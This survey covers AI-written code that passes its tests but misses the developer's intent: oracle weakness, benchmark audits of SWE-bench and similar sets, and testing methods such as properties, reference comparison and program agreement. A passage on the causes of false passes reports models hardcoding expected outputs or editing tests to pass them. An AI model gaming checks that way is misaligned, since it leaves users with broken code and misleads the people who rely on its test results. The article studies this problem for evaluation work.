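# Combining static and dynamic analysis to judge AI-generated code that passes its tests but misses the developer's intent

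## What does it mean for code to pass its tests but miss the request?

A language model can write code that passes every available test but doesn't do what the user wanted. Programmers had this problem long before AI, because a test checks a program only on particular inputs and the program may fail on others. Language models make the problem more pressing. They produce code faster than people can review it, as Lahiri argues in *Intent Formalization* (2026), and the code usually looks right, so its errors are hard to spot. Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap".

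There are two broad ways to look for such errors. Dynamic analysis runs the code on chosen inputs and observes what happens; ordinary testing is the most familiar form. Static analysis examines the code without running it, using fixed rules, mathematical reasoning or a language model. Hybrid analysis uses both kinds of evidence to judge a program.

### Tests, intent and the false pass

In code benchmarks, the standard sets of programming tasks for comparing models, code is functionally correct if it passes all the tests supplied for its task. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for judging functions that a model writes from English descriptions this way, and released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The usual alternative was to score code by its textual resemblance to a reference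 solution, a program that researchers accept as correct. But many different programs can do the same job, and Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher on resemblance than right ones. Running tests is a clearly better measure, but seven or eight tests cover very little of what a function might have to handle.

Outside the benchmarks, "functional correctness" has a broader meaning. ISO (2023), the international standards body, defines it as the capability to give accurate results to a product's intended users, and the definition does not mention tests. The standard places functional correctness under functional suitability, which covers "stated and implied needs". Implied needs matter here because intent is what the person asking for the code wants it to do, including requirements they did not write down.

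Semantic alignment is how faithfully the code implements the request, whether or not a test checks it. Researchers also use the term in autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematical prose into a language that a computer can check. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026) describes how a translation can pass the checker but state a different theorem from the one in the prose. The corresponding failure in code is a false pass, where a program passes every available test but violates the intent, or whatever reference stands for the intent in an experiment.

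Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide a test into four parts: an input, the program, its output, and the test oracle, which decides whether the output is right. Their example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Running it on 1900 is easy, but the oracle needs the rule about century years to determine that the right answer is "no". Most real programs have no such ready-made rule.

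### A worked example

Suppose a user makes this request: "return the names of customers who spent more than 100 in total, each once, in alphabetical order, without changing the input". The input is a list of orders, each a pair of a name and an amount. A model answers with this Python function:

```python
def big_spenders(orders):
    orders.sort()
    names = []
    for name, amount in orders:
        if amount > 100 and name not in names:
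            names.append(name)
    return names
```

The only test expects `["Ana"]` for the input `[("Ana", 150), ("Bo", 40)]`. The function returns `["Ana"]`, so it is functionally correct by the benchmark definition.

The function still has two defects. The line `orders.sort()` reorders the user's list, although the request rules out changing the input. The function also compares each order with 100, rather than each customer's total as requested, so it leaves out a customer with two orders of 60, who has spent 120 and belongs in the result.

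The request also leaves open whether refunds count. Suppose a customer paid 150 and later got 80 back, which appears in the list as a negative amount. The function returns the customer's name, which is right if refunds don't count, because the total is then 150, but wrong if they do, because the total is then 70. Fixing the second defect by adding up all the amounts would make the function count refunds without anyone having decided that it should.

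### Four causes of a false pass

Weak tests let an error through, but the error itself can come from a requirement the user left unstated, a requirement the model misread, or code the model wrote to satisfy the tests. These causes often occur together.

The test in the example is weak in its input and also in its oracle. Each customer has a single order, so order amounts and totals are the same thing, and the wrong rule gives the right answer. The input is also in alphabetical order already, so sorting it changes nothing. A shuffled input would not have helped, because the test compares only the returned names and never checks the list afterwards. That is a fault in the oracle, and Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, give a definition that fits it. Let *a* be a run of the program, *D*(*a*) the statement that the oracle accepts the run, and *G*(*a*) the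 statement that an ideal, always correct oracle would accept it. The oracle is sound if

*D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*).

An oracle that ignores the state of the list is unsound because it accepts runs that break the request. By contrast, comparing the returned names would be enough to catch the totals defect if a test included a customer with several small orders.

Language models tend to write tests with both weaknesses. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) reports a bias towards "happy-path" inputs, the ordinary valid cases. Coverage was only 0.100 for `catch` constructs, which handle errors, and 0.312 for `default` constructs, which handle whatever no other case covers. The tests were also poor at checking the contents of a returned object, beyond basics such as whether it existed. Sometimes no relevant test exists. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), two PhD students read model-written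 changes to open-source projects and found some that passed all the tests without implementing the right fix or feature. This happened where the original change had come with no test of its own.

Weak tests often miss more than a forgotten corner case. *SWE-ABS* (2026) examined 100 patches (changes to existing code) that a benchmark's original tests had accepted and a stronger set rejected. It classed 47% as logic errors and 35% as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but overlooked edge conditions. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, lists "mutation or aliasing errors" among the realistic ways for wrong code to pass tests. The in-place sort is an error of this kind because the function and its caller share one list, so a change made by the function also affects the caller. An audit in *SWE-Proof* (2026) overturned 26.8% of the patches that had passed every test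 in one well-known benchmark. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends treating a passing patch as "a hypothesis about correctness".

Code can also do everything the user wrote and still miss a requirement they left unstated. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For `[1,2,3,2,4]`, this could mean returning `[1,2,3,4]`, which keeps one copy of each number, or `[1,3,4]`, which drops every repeated number. A model typically writes code for the first interpretation, while a human colleague might ask which one the user meant.

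*DevIntent* (Haing, Vidra and Setty, 2026) created such cases on purpose by deleting requirements from problem descriptions in an extended version of HumanEval and keeping hidden tests for what was deleted. One shortened request was to return the unique elements of a list, and the deleted requirement was ascending order. For both models tested, every solution that passed the visible test failed the hidden one. Another problem, on prime factors, had the same hidden requirement, but every solution met it because the standard way of factorizing produces the factors in ascending order. So an unstated requirement causes harm only when the usual way of writing the code doesn't already satisfy it.

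It is a stretch to call some of these hidden requirements the developer's intent. In one problem, the visible request is to swap the case of each letter in a string, and the hidden requirement is to reverse the string if it contains no letters. No competent programmer would guess that. Code that misses it is a false pass by definition, but it seems odd to blame the model. The refund question is different because a careful programmer could have noticed and raised it.

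Misreading concerns requirements stated in the text. The customer request includes the words "in total", and the function ignores them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging the Gap between User Intent and LLM* that models sometimes misunderstand a requirement outright, so that better reasoning or later repair only builds on the mistake. Their method asks the model a checklist of questions about the requirement, compares its answers with reference answers, and rewrites the requirement where they differ. The idea is plausible, though their leading example illustrates it imperfectly. A model's program for a repeated-subtraction problem ran past the time limit, and the guidance that led to a working version included advice to use the Euclidean algorithm, which is at least partly a hint about method. The program also failed its tests, so it was not a false pass. A misreading leads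 to a false pass only when the tests do not check the misread words, and the method would not catch that case because it stops as soon as the code passes the public tests.

The remaining cause is that a model wrote the code to satisfy the tests. In the crudest case, the customer function would be the single line `return ["Ana"]`, which passes. Haing and colleagues review earlier work in which models hardcoded the expected outputs or edited the tests, and they distinguish this from their own subject, code that passes valid tests legitimately but violates unstated intent. The two are harder to tell apart in practice, because a function that handles only the tested case may be a genuine but shallow attempt. *SWE-ABS* connects shallow patches with training that rewards models for passing tests. This is a reasonable guess, but sorting 100 patches into error types cannot confirm it.

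### What running and reading can each establish

Running a program shows what it does on one input, in one environment. Black, Guttman and Okun (2021), in *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*, written for the US standards agency NIST, say an advantage of dynamic testing is that it gives few false alarms, if any. The drawback is that nobody can test every input unless the set of possible inputs is tiny. The customer function accepts lists of any length, so infinitely many lists remain untried no matter how many runs succeed.

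The low rate of false alarms also depends on the oracle, because tests that demand more than the request states can reject good code. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) addresses this opposite error by loosening such tests and regrading existing patches. In Barr and colleagues' terms, these tests are incomplete because *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*) fails, meaning that the oracle rejects a run that an ideal oracle would accept.

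Static analysis can cover all paths, a path being one route through a program's branches and loops. To do this, an analyzer usually works with a simplified model of the program. A cautious analyzer uses a model that includes everything the program can do, so if nothing in the model breaks a given rule, nothing in the program does either, even on inputs that nobody has tried. But the model may also include behavior that the program can never produce, and the analyzer gives a false warning if only that behavior breaks the rule. For instance, a function might divide by a count only after checking that the count is not zero. An analyzer whose model leaves out the check will warn of a division by zero that never happens. Du, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Position Paper*, name this kind of over-approximation, of paths and of the values data can take, as one reason why conventional static tools give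 too many false warnings.

Not every static method offers such a guarantee. Black and colleagues describe methods ranging from a simple search for outdated functions to tools that can verify that code faithfully implements a communication protocol. A language model that reads the code and gives an opinion offers no guarantee, and it can miss real errors and report false ones.

Static and dynamic analysis overlap in part. Ernst (2003), in *Static and dynamic analysis*, observed that some methods of both kinds consider a subset of all possible executions and generalize from it. He urged researchers to build analyses that combine the strengths of both, and hybrid checks of AI-written code are a later attempt to do this.

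Neither static nor dynamic analysis supplies the developer's intent. Black and colleagues note that verification always needs some outside reference, such as a specification or a list of known weaknesses. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would point to in defence of an oracle's verdict. For the two defects in the customer function, one can point to the words of the request, but for refunds there is nothing to point to. A run would show what the function does with a particular negative amount, and static analysis might establish what it does with all of them, but neither would show whether the user wanted that behaviour. Lahiri concludes more generally that only the user can finally say whether a specification is correct. Experiments therefore have to use a substitute, such as hidden tests or a reference solution, which also depends on the judgment of whoever wrote it. Haing and colleagues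 report that "intent" in their benchmark is the judgment of a single annotator.

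## How often does code that passes its tests miss what was wanted?

Published estimates of how often passing programs miss the developer's intent range from about 1% to more than 60%. Much of this variation arises because studies used different substitutes for that intent, so the figures mean little without knowing how researchers obtained them.

### Deleting requirements from the request

The highest estimates come from *DevIntent*, Haing and colleagues' benchmark of problems with requirements deleted from their descriptions. Each of its 49 problems is a self-contained Python function with one visible test and up to three hidden ones. Each model wrote five solutions per problem from the shortened description.

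The Intent Violation Rate (IVR) of a problem is

IVR = *n*(violating) / *n*(stated passed),

where *n*(stated passed) is the number of solutions that pass the visible test, and *n*(violating) is the number of those that fail at least one hidden test. If four of the five solutions pass the visible test and one of the four fails a hidden test, the rate is 0.25. A model's overall rate is the mean over all problems with at least one solution that passed the visible test. Solutions that fail the visible test don't count at all, so the rate describes only code that a developer relying on that test would have accepted.

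Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the visible tests 94.3% of the time and had an IVR of 54.5% (95% confidence interval 40.4% to 68.1%). GPT-4.1 passed 92.7% of the time and had an IVR of 63.5% (50.0% to 76.5%). The intervals are wide because there are few problems, and they overlap, so the results don't show that either model is better.

On 45 of the 47 problems that counted for Sonnet and 42 of the 46 for GPT-4.1, either all of the model's passing solutions broke a hidden requirement or none did. Haing and colleagues conclude that the violations are systematic rather than random. Every passing solution broke a hidden requirement on 25 problems for Sonnet and on the same 25 for GPT-4.1. Since the two models come from different companies, the cause probably lies in the prompts. If so, the overall rate depends heavily on which requirements the researchers chose to delete.

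A developer might expect a model to supply some of the deleted requirements. Ascending order in HumanEval/34, the problem about unique elements, is perhaps one, although keeping the original order would be just as natural. But in HumanEval/88, the model receives a request for a sorted copy of a list, and the deleted rule is to sort in ascending order if the first and last elements add up to an odd number and in descending order if the sum is even. Nobody could infer that rule, or the one in HumanEval/161 about reversing strings without letters. Every solution from both models failed on HumanEval/88 and HumanEval/161, so at least part of the rate is due to information missing from the prompt.

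It is hard to tell how large that part is. Haing and colleagues confirmed that correct reference solutions pass all the hidden tests, but this shows only that someone who knows the full requirements can meet them. The study did not give the models the full descriptions, which would have shown how many violations disappear once the information is there. It also did not give the shortened descriptions to human programmers, which would have shown which requirements a person would have guessed. In the customer function from the previous section, for example, deleting the words "in total" from the request would make comparing each order with 100 a defensible reading, but code that did so would still fail a hidden test on totals and count as a violation.

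The benchmark has other weaknesses besides its reliance on a single annotator. A Claude model helped draft some of the hidden tests. The paper is also unclear about whether the models saw the visible test. Its method description lists the test as an input, but the prompt template in the appendix contains only the task description. If the models did see the test, its example could have revealed a deleted requirement. For example, the visible test for HumanEval/34 expects `[-2, 4, 6]`, which is in ascending order.

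The IVR probably best measures how often models fail to restore a missing requirement by habit. It is much weaker evidence of how often they misjudge ordinary users, who do not leave out requirements to test a model.

### Comparing passing patches with the developers' own

In real software projects, the change the developers made can serve as the reference, without any deliberate deletions. SWE-bench, a benchmark that draws on 12 open-source Python projects, uses such changes. An agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run commands, receives the description of a past issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests from the developers' fix. Some of these must change from failing to passing, and others must keep passing. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human experts screened for quality.

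Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches by three agents, all of which had passed on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix, so Wang and colleagues started by running all the others too. They found that 68 patches (7.8%) broke something elsewhere in the project.

They then built PatchDiff, which searches for inputs on which the agent's patch and the developers' patch behave differently. PatchDiff runs the project's tests and records the chain of calls from each test to the changed code. From these chains it selects up to ten functions that the tests call directly, preferring those closest to the change. For each function, a language model (GPT-4o mini) reads both patches and the surrounding code, and writes tests that should pass with one patch and fail with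 the other. If a test fails with both, the model gets two chances to repair it. To help filter out tests whose results vary by chance, PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch, and keeps it only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), and 215 of these had also passed the developers' full set of tests. But a difference is not necessarily an error. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

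One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. In a special mode, creating a point raised an error about imaginary coordinates even when the coordinates were real. The agent's patch switched off the check in that mode, which removed the error but also let the library accept imaginary coordinates. Half of the 22 wrong patches, including this one, did what the issue asked but damaged something else.

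The undecided patches are harder to interpret. For example, in the plotting library Matplotlib, saving a figure failed because one of its attributes could not be stored. The agent's patch left the attribute empty after the figure was reloaded, whereas the developers' version kept it available. The issue did not specify which behavior was right. Two-thirds of the inspected patches had this difficulty, which also arose with the refunds in the customer function.

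Wang and colleagues assumed that wrong patches were as common among all 260 as among the 77 they inspected. After adding the wrong patches that only the full test suite had caught, they estimated that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong. They report that these patches inflate the agents' scores, by 6.2 percentage points according to the abstract and 6.4 according to the text. The 11% estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong. Counting all of them as wrong would raise it to about 31%. More testing could not narrow that range much, because the issues leave unclear what the code should do.

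### Re-audits in 2026

The three agents in that study had solved between 53% and 62% of the tasks. By the end of 2025, the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 78.8%. *SWE-ABS* applied stricter tests to 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 of these newer agents, and 2,184 of the patches (19.78%) failed. The leading agent's score fell to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

In the first of three rounds, a language model wrote new tests from the issue, the developers' patch and the existing tests. The second round used program slicing, a static technique that traces which lines affect a changed line or depend on it, to find relevant code that the tests had not reached. In the third, the model wrote wrong patches that still passed the tests, and then wrote tests to reject them. The first round exposed at least one bad patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Reaching more code through slicing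 raised the number only to 198, while checking the code's behavior more carefully in the third round raised it to 251.

The measured rate depends heavily on how thorough the tests are. An earlier set of additional tests, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1%. A recorded pass can also be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that UTBoost's developers also repaired the scripts that read the test logs, and that this alone changed the outcomes of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

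Stricter tests can also reject good code. The model that wrote the *SWE-ABS* tests had access to the developers' patch, and the researchers found that in 53 of the 500 tasks the new tests required details specific to that patch. They revised or removed those tests before calculating the 19.78%. Without the 53 tasks, they counted 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%. About a tenth of the tasks account for nearly a quarter of the rejections, even after the revision. This could be because those tasks are harder or because some of the revised tests are still too strict.

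*SWE-ABS* goes further than its evidence in describing all the rejected patches as semantically incorrect. The researchers found an error type for every patch in a hand-checked sample of 100. But when Wang and colleagues examined patches for the same benchmark that differed from the developers' version, they could not decide whether the patches were correct in about two-thirds of cases. The samples differ, but some of the patches *SWE-ABS* rejected were probably ambiguous too.

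OpenAI's audits concentrated on correct code that tests reject. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or the description of at least 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, but the issue never mentioned that name, so a correct patch that used any other name failed.

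The agent in that task, like a model given HumanEval/88, must pass a hidden test for a requirement that it cannot learn from the request. Haing and colleagues would count the failure as a violation of intent, while OpenAI counts the test as broken. OpenAI's view seems better when neither the request nor the surrounding code points to the requirement.

The same audit found that models had seen some of the benchmark's solutions in training, so a model can pass a hidden test without having understood the request. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software, so it did not have to infer what the developers wanted.

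OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with harder tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Only a minority of the faults would let incorrect code pass. The AI-assisted review found tests that check too little of the requested feature in 4.1% of tasks, and human engineers chose this label more often than any other in 9.4% of tasks.

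These percentages are smaller than the average drop of 16.46 points that *SWE-ABS* found in scores after adding tests to a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. OpenAI counted tasks rather than measuring scores, and a single weak task can let through a bad patch from every agent that attempts it. OpenAI's reviewers also looked closely only at the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they would have missed weak tests in the rest.

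A third audit of SWE-Bench Pro gives an intermediate figure. Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, drew 30 tasks at random and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that, in this audit, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong code 8.5% of the time and rejected correct code 24% of the time. Datacurve's own benchmark did far better in the same comparison. The exact numbers should be treated with caution because Datacurve has a commercial interest and relied on an LLM judge, but the high rate of rejecting correct code agrees with what OpenAI found.

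### What maintainers reject

Another approach is to ask maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches from five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. METR estimates that they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

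That estimate allows for maintainers rejecting some human-written patches too. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. It therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

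Neither gap is a rate of false passes, because a maintainer can reject code that does exactly what the issue asked. METR's reviewers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not correctly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons mean that the code does the wrong thing.

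The reasons maintainers rejected passing patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also flagged more of its passing patches for not solving the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many failures shifted from failed tests to code quality problems alone. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors, so style explains only part of the gap.

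The study's conditions helped the models in some ways and hurt them in others. The maintainers did not have the projects' usual automated checks, so they may have overlooked some errors, and METR told them to ignore missing tests. But the models had only one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after comments, and METR does not claim that the models were incapable of doing better. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the results may not hold for later ones.

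A smaller METR study, *Research Update* (2025), separates the reasons more clearly. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and METR staff reviewed 15 of the resulting patches. Only four had passed the developers' tests, and none of the four was ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting problems, but only one got the core functionality wrong. The failure rate among passing patches was therefore 25% if judged by behavior and 100% if judged by readiness to merge, though four patches are far too few to estimate either rate for other code.

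Some newer benchmarks build the maintainers' standard into the grading. In FrontierCode, which the AI company Cognition released in June 2026, a patch passes only if it has no faults that would lead a maintainer to block it. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports a false positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the criteria include correct behavior, the safety of existing functions, style, and project conventions. A pass on FrontierCode is therefore better evidence of usable code than a pass on tests alone, but code that fails may still have done what the user wanted and only broken a convention.

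### Why the rates cannot be averaged

Wu and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of patches and benchmarks and declined to combine their error rates, partly for statistical reasons. Wang and colleagues found 22 wrong patches among 77 that already behaved differently from the developers' version, so 28.6% is not an error rate for passing patches in general. OpenAI's 59.4% likewise applies only to tasks that a model had often failed.

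Studies differ in what they mean by "passes its tests". Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which the tests came from an automatic generator instead of the developers. Of the patches that passed them, 50 of 229 (21.8%) from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 (33.0%) from GPT-4o failed the benchmark's own tests. These rates measure how far the generated tests fall short of the benchmark's. The experiment counts a patch as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests, while *SWE-ABS* treats such a patch only as a candidate for further testing.

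The remaining difficulty is that each study uses a different stand-in for intent, so the same function can be judged differently even when what the user wanted is the same. A larger sample would not fix this. Suppose a model repairs the customer function so that it leaves its input unchanged and includes refunds in each customer's total, but the developers' version ignores refunds. PatchDiff could find an order list on which the two versions differ. The model's code would fail a test that took its expected output from the developers' version. A reviewer who had only the request could not determine whether the code was right, and a maintainer might accept the treatment of refunds but send the function back for lack of documentation.

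Comparisons within a study are safer because the same patches are judged by two standards. UTBoost and *SWE-ABS* give different results for the same 11,041 patches, so the difference must come from the tests. METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had already passed the tests, so their objections concern what the tests missed or were never meant to check.

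## What can running the code reveal, and who decides the right answer?

Running a program reveals a fault only if the input triggers the fault and the tester can recognize the result as wrong. Adding tests increases the chance that an input triggers the fault, but the tester must still determine the right result, which is often the harder problem.

### Why a finite set of tests misses faults

Suppose a fault shows on a fraction *p* of inputs, and a tester tries *n* inputs chosen independently at random. Each input misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them miss it with probability

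(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, this is about 37%. Cutting the risk to 5% takes 299 inputs. If the fault shows on only one input in 10,000, it takes about 30,000.

The value of *p* depends on how the tester chooses inputs. If a test generator gives every order a different name, for example, the totals defect in the customer function never appears, so *p* is zero and no number of such tests will find it. People and language models rarely choose inputs at random, so they can do much better than the formula predicts or, if they stick to ordinary cases, much worse.

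Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of the problem in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* Their tool, EvalPlus, raised HumanEval's average from 9.6 tests per problem to 764.1. ChatGPT wrote the first new inputs after seeing a reference solution, and the tool then varied them, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. Across the 26 models tested, pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes every test, fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on *k*. One ChatGPT program was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order, but it sorted them and then converted them to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The original tests missed the mistake, and a new test with `[6,8,1]` as both lists exposed it.

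Liu and colleagues also selected a much smaller set of tests, averaging 16.1 per problem, that caught wrong programs about as well. They chose tests that reached different parts of the code, caught artificial bugs or rejected other models' wrong programs. The choice of inputs therefore seems to matter more than their number, although they needed the large set to find the good ones.

### Tests written by people and by models

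Some results are wrong under almost any request, such as a crash or an error reported by a memory-error detector. To judge any other result, the tester needs an oracle that fits the request.

The oracle for a hand-written test is the output that a person wrote down. This assumes that the person knows the right answer and picks an input on which a wrong program would give a different one. Even the right answer can be hard to supply. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, asked programmers what a function that finds the smallest missing number, starting from 0, should return for `[1,2,4,6]`. Half of those who had to supply the output themselves said 3, but the right answer is 0.

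A language model that writes tests needs some basis for the expected outputs. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much a specification helps. A coding model received a short request that left out some edge cases, such as what to do when a lower limit exceeds the upper one. A second model then wrote tests without seeing the code, because a model that sees buggy code tends to treat the bug as intended. In one condition, the second model had only the request and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. In the other, it also had the specification as a list of separately checkable requirements, and wrote one test for each. It wrote the same number of tests in both conditions. A hand-written test suite, which no model saw, determined whether the code was correct.

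On the eight main tasks, 30 of the 48 programs had bugs. Tests written from the specification caught all 30, while tests written from the request alone caught 18. The model's tests caught 27 when it had the specification as a paragraph instead of a list, and 2 when it had no specification but had to plan its tests case by case. The improvement therefore came mostly from the specification's content rather than its format.

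The specification also prevented false alarms. On three further tasks with trickier rules, tests written from the request alone rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while tests written from the specification never did. One task was to turn a positive integer into a spreadsheet column name. In all three attempts without the specification, the model's tests required an error for an input of 0, but the reference solution returned an empty string. In a separate experiment that used functions from Python's standard library as the standard of correctness, the false-alarm rate was 68% without the specification and 0% with it.

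These differences are large partly because the comparison gives one tester information that the other has to guess. The specification contains the requirements that the request leaves out, much as the hidden tests in *DevIntent* check deleted requirements. Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment shows that a model can turn written requirements into reliable tests, but not that it can work out what a user left unsaid. When the model had to derive the obligations from the request, it recovered only part of the benefit.

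Haeri and Ghelichi also tested the effect of a flawed specification. Removing its rules about invalid inputs cut the number of bugs caught from 30 to 6, although the remaining tests were accurate. Adding a false rule that described the buggy behavior as correct left detection at 30 because the correct rule was still there, but 15 of the 87 tests expected the wrong result. A specification for the customer function would have the same limits. If it requires totals, a model can write a test with two orders of 60. If it doesn't mention refunds, either no test will cover them or the model will have to guess the expected result.

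### Properties and postconditions

A property is a statement that should be true for every valid input, so the tester does not need a separate expected output for each one. A postcondition is a property of a function's result, often written as an assertion that the computer can check after each run. For the customer function, suitable properties are that the names are in alphabetical order, that no name appears twice, and that the input list is unchanged. Checking these on random lists would soon expose the reordering.

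Checking properties works only if they capture enough of the intent, and it is easy to capture too little. A function that always returned an empty list would satisfy all three properties above. Lahiri describes the same weakness in a specification that expert reviewers had labeled "strong", for a function that finds the common elements of two arrays. The specification required every element of the result to be in both arrays and ruled out repeats, but it did not require the result to include every common element, so an empty result satisfied it. The corrected version states that an element is in the result if and only if it is in both arrays.

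An automated check found this error. It starts from a correct input and output, alters the output, and tests whether the specification still accepts it. If it does, the specification may be too weak. A specification that accepts wrong results is unsound in Barr and colleagues' terms but incomplete in Lahiri's, because Lahiri reverses the meanings of "sound" and "complete". The check needs some correct outputs to start with, so it still needs an oracle.

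Language models can write useful postconditions from ordinary documentation. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023) tested them on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects, and the postconditions exposed 64 bugs. Lahiri reports that this was one in eight of the bugs, including some that an established tool had missed. That is a good result for a method that needs only a description of the code, but the postconditions still missed most of the bugs.

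A model can also invent a property that nobody asked for. Haeri and Ghelichi had a model write general properties from the short request and check them on many random inputs. These checks caught 28 of the 30 bugs, far more than the model's individual edge-case tests. But 2 of the 15 sets of properties rejected the correct reference solution because they required an error for the Roman numeral "IIII", when the specification prohibited invalid characters but not unusual ways of writing four.

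The model may make the same mistake in the property as in the program. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) gives an example in which a model wrote a program and, independently, a postcondition for the same task. Both contained the same error, so the wrong program satisfied the postcondition.

### Reference solutions

In differential testing, the tester runs two programs on the same inputs and compares the results. If one is a reference solution, it provides the expected output for as many inputs as the tester wants, which is how EvalPlus could add hundreds of tests per problem. This assumes that the reference always does what the user wants.

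That assumption fails when the reference solution is wrong, and Liu and colleagues found errors in some of HumanEval's solutions. It also fails on inputs that the request was never meant to cover. Two correct versions of a function for positive numbers may behave differently when given −3. EvalPlus therefore uses conditions such as `n > 0` to exclude invalid inputs from the comparison. Such a condition would not settle how the customer function should handle refunds, because a negative amount might be valid.

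Comparing only the returned values can also miss what a program does while it runs. *EnvTrace* (van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for code that controls instruments at a synchrotron, a facility that produces intense X-rays. The tool runs the model's code and the reference code in a simulator and records every change of state, such as a motor's new position, and when it happened. It then aligns the two records and scores how well they match. When the task doesn't involve temperature, 80% of the score depends on making the right changes and 20% on timing. A similar record for the customer function would show that it reordered the list, even if it returned the right names.

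But the more details the tool compares, the more ways correct code can differ from the reference. Van der Vleuten and colleagues give the example of taking a measurement every 20°C while heating a sample to 200°C. One program might set the target to 200°C and measure whenever the temperature crosses a multiple of 20. Another might set each step as a separate target. Both take the required measurements, but their records differ. To reduce the penalty for such differences, the researchers give less weight to timing and the temperature profile, and use the best score when there are several references. Someone still has to decide which differences matter to the user, as the researchers did when they chose these weights.

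### Agreement among sampled programs

If there is no reference, a tester can ask a model for several programs and compare them with each other. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, give this idea a mathematical basis. Let Π₁ and Π₂ be two programs that the model writes independently for the same task, *X* a random input, and *f* the correct function. The incoherence *I* and the error *E* are

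*I* = P(Π₁(*X*) ≠ Π₂(*X*)) and *E* = P(Π₁(*X*) ≠ *f*(*X*)).

If the two programs give different outputs, at least one of them differs from *f*. Each program is wrong with probability *E*, so the probability that at least one is wrong is at most 2*E*. It follows that

*I* ≤ 2*E*.

If two programs disagree on 20% of inputs, the model's error is at least 10%, and establishing this doesn't require knowing the right outputs.

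The researchers tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, with 10 programs per task and 1,000 inputs. A model's programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks where it made errors and 66% of those in HumanEval. When the programs agreed, the mean error was still 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with the usual 30% and 11%.

More inputs would not have helped much. For GPT-4o on MBPP, increasing them from 100 to 10,000 raised the detection rate only from 68% to 74%. Increasing the number of programs from 10 to 50 raised it from 72% to 81%, but the cost of querying the model rose from about $9 to $44. Rearranging the missed-fault formula shows that, to conclude with probability 1 − *δ* that the programs disagree on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs, the tester needs about log(*δ*)/log(1 − *ε*) random comparisons without a disagreement. Even then, the error could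 be large, because the inequality puts only a lower limit on it. For example, if every program makes the mistake of comparing each order with 100, they will all agree.

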